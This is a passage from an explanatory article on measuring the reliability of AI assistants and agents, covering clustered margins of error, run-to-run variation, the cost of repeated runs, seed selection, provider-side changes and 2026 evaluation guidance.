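The average success rate is 85.9%. The evaluator clusters the margin of error by task because results from ten wordings of the same request are not independent. The 200 per-task success rates have a variance of 0.0786, so the standard error is √(0.0786/200), or 2.0 points. This gives a 95% interval from 82.0% to 89.8%. Treating all 6,000 runs as independent would have given a margin of 0.9 points instead of 3.9.

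Across the three runs, 30 of the 2,000 prompts changed result at least once. Faghih and colleagues found about the same rate of numerical noise under greedy decoding. These changes hardly affect the average, but if they occurred in 12 of the 130 tasks that had looked perfect, only 118 tasks, or 59%, would have worked under every wording in every run.

The 12 tasks the assistant never completed correctly need a closer look, starting with their answer keys. Zhang and colleagues checked 18 school mathematics questions that a model nearly always got wrong, giving much the same answer each time, and found that 44% were mislabeled or ambiguous. In this example the keys are correct, and all 12 tasks involve gift cards or orders that arrived in two parcels. The company can send such requests to its staff. The assistant averages 91.4% on the other 188 tasks.

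The finished report fits on a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, prompt template, greedy decoding, number format, serving software, processor type, test date |
| Test | 200 tasks from last quarter's requests, ten wordings each, three runs in production |
| Average success rate | 85.9% (82.0% to 89.8%) |
| Tasks solved under every wording in every run | 59% (52% to 66%) |
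| Tasks never solved | 12, listed with the full conversations |
| Prompts that changed between runs | 30 of 2,000 |
| Not covered | Kinds of request too rare to appear among the 200 tasks |

A sample of 200 random tasks has about a 5% chance of missing a kind of request that makes up 1.5% of traffic, by the rule of three.

The company later rewrites the prompt template and runs the 2,000 prompts again. The average rises to 87.4%, a net gain of 30 prompts. But 110 prompts have started to work and 80 have stopped, far more than noise would explain. The new report should list the 80, because customers who send those requests will find that the service has broken. To judge whether the gain will extend to new tasks, the evaluator calculates the change for each of the 200 tasks and a margin of error from those changes. Any other configuration change, such as a new model, number format or serving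 software version, requires the same retest.

### Cost

Repeated testing is expensive, especially for agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of d points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

$$\frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of the benchmark for each agent, where s is the standard deviation between runs. At the median s of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, that means nine runs for a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, 36 runs are 18,000 attempts. Their own attempts averaged about 430,000 tokens each, so this would take nearly eight billion tokens per agent.

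They accept that this is a serious burden for academic groups, but consider badly informed decisions worse. That depends on the decision. A company choosing between agents ten points apart may need only one run of each, and a company that can't afford 36 runs can avoid claiming a one-point gain. Evaluators can also save money by adding runs only until the margin of error is narrow enough, as Hariri and colleagues suggest. Evaluators should fix the target width in advance, because someone who stops as soon as one model pulls ahead will often stop when that model has just been lucky.

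### Choosing a lucky seed

An operator who can fix the seed can also try many seeds and keep the one that scores best. Suppose a system solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Scores then vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 20 seeds will score about 87.5% on average. On 100 new tasks, that best seed's expected score is still 80%.

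The 87.5% is misleading as a forecast for new requests. But if the company's workload consists of exactly those 100 prompts and the configuration is frozen, the company will get that success rate, and choosing the seed is a sensible way to improve the product.

For any other workload, the operator should choose the seed using one set of tasks, report the score on another, and disclose how many seeds it tried. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives the same advice about prompts and other settings, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. Testing on a separate set also shows whether a seed's effect carries over to new tasks. Avoiding a seed like the one that ruined most of Prejzner's tool-calling tasks could have a lasting benefit if the same fault recurs on other tasks.

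### Changes by the provider

A customer who keeps the same settings on a hosted model can still get a different system next month. The Network, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers may serve the same model with different number formats or context lengths, and that software bugs can degrade it unnoticed. Blackwell and colleagues ran a test 90 times on the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with each of two providers. The model averaged 83.3% with one and 84.0% with the other, a small gap but larger than chance would readily explain.

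Server traffic can also affect results. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that one of its main results was 0.99 on a quiet server and 0.89 on a loaded one, and describes batch invariance as necessary but not sufficient. Mistral, one of the providers tested, rejected requests that contained a seed.

A report on a hosted system should therefore include a date, and the customer should keep checking the system. One inexpensive check is to send the same 100 prompts every day and count how many results differ from the original results. If noise changes 2% of results, an alarm set at seven changes will give a false alarm about once every eight months. An update that changes 10% of results has an 88% chance of triggering the alarm on the first day.

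### When the plain average is enough

The plain average is still the right figure for expected total cost. If the support assistant handles a million requests a year and each failure costs $3 of staff time, a 14.1% failure rate costs $423,000 a year on average. This holds whether the failures are random or always come from the same tasks, as long as the tested tasks resemble the traffic and every failure costs the same.

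Over many independent uses, the actual cost will be close to the expected cost, but not if one fixed choice affects every request. The average is also not enough when the costs of failures don't simply add up. If a customer leaves after a third failure, three failures for that customer cost more than one failure each for three customers, so the company needs to know whether the same people keep seeing failures.

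### What evaluators report in 2026

Many published scores still come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as standard in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and add that papers too rarely state the number of runs.

Some recent benchmarks repeat part of the test. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on production work, ran its best configuration three times and found a margin of 1.83 points. It concludes that the ranking of configurations is reproducible, but repeating only one of them can't establish that. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) ran the full evaluation three times on each of two models and found standard deviations of up to 4.3 points, much smaller than the main differences it reports, which range from 15.7 to 40.5 points. Three runs are enough to support effects that large, but not to show which individual tasks are reliable.

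*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for software engineering research that treats repeated runs as fundamental and an average alone as a partial description. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, ran 50 tasks five times per setting. Its near-greedy setting used a temperature of 0.05 because greedy decoding was exactly repeatable on its server, so a study at temperature 0 "would measure nothing here". But for a hospital that ran the same server in the same way, zero variation between runs would be the correct finding, and the next step would be to test other wordings.

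Official guidance has moved in this direction without setting numerical requirements. Under the Network's July 2026 document, evaluators should reflect the conditions of use, run several trials per task, keep full logs and report uncertainty. They should also match the statistic to the purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk. The document leaves the number of trials to the budget and doesn't cover agents.

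NIST asked for comments on its draft of AI 800-2 until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a fundamental requirement, and they run each task five times themselves. They also ask for each task's variance, results when prompts are reworded, and worst-case outcomes. Across 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, they found that reliability improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily.

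They argue that a system that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its operator can target the known failures. That is true if the operator has found them, as the support company did with its gift cards. But if a system can recognise a bad answer, a retry may fix an unpredictable failure but never a permanent one.
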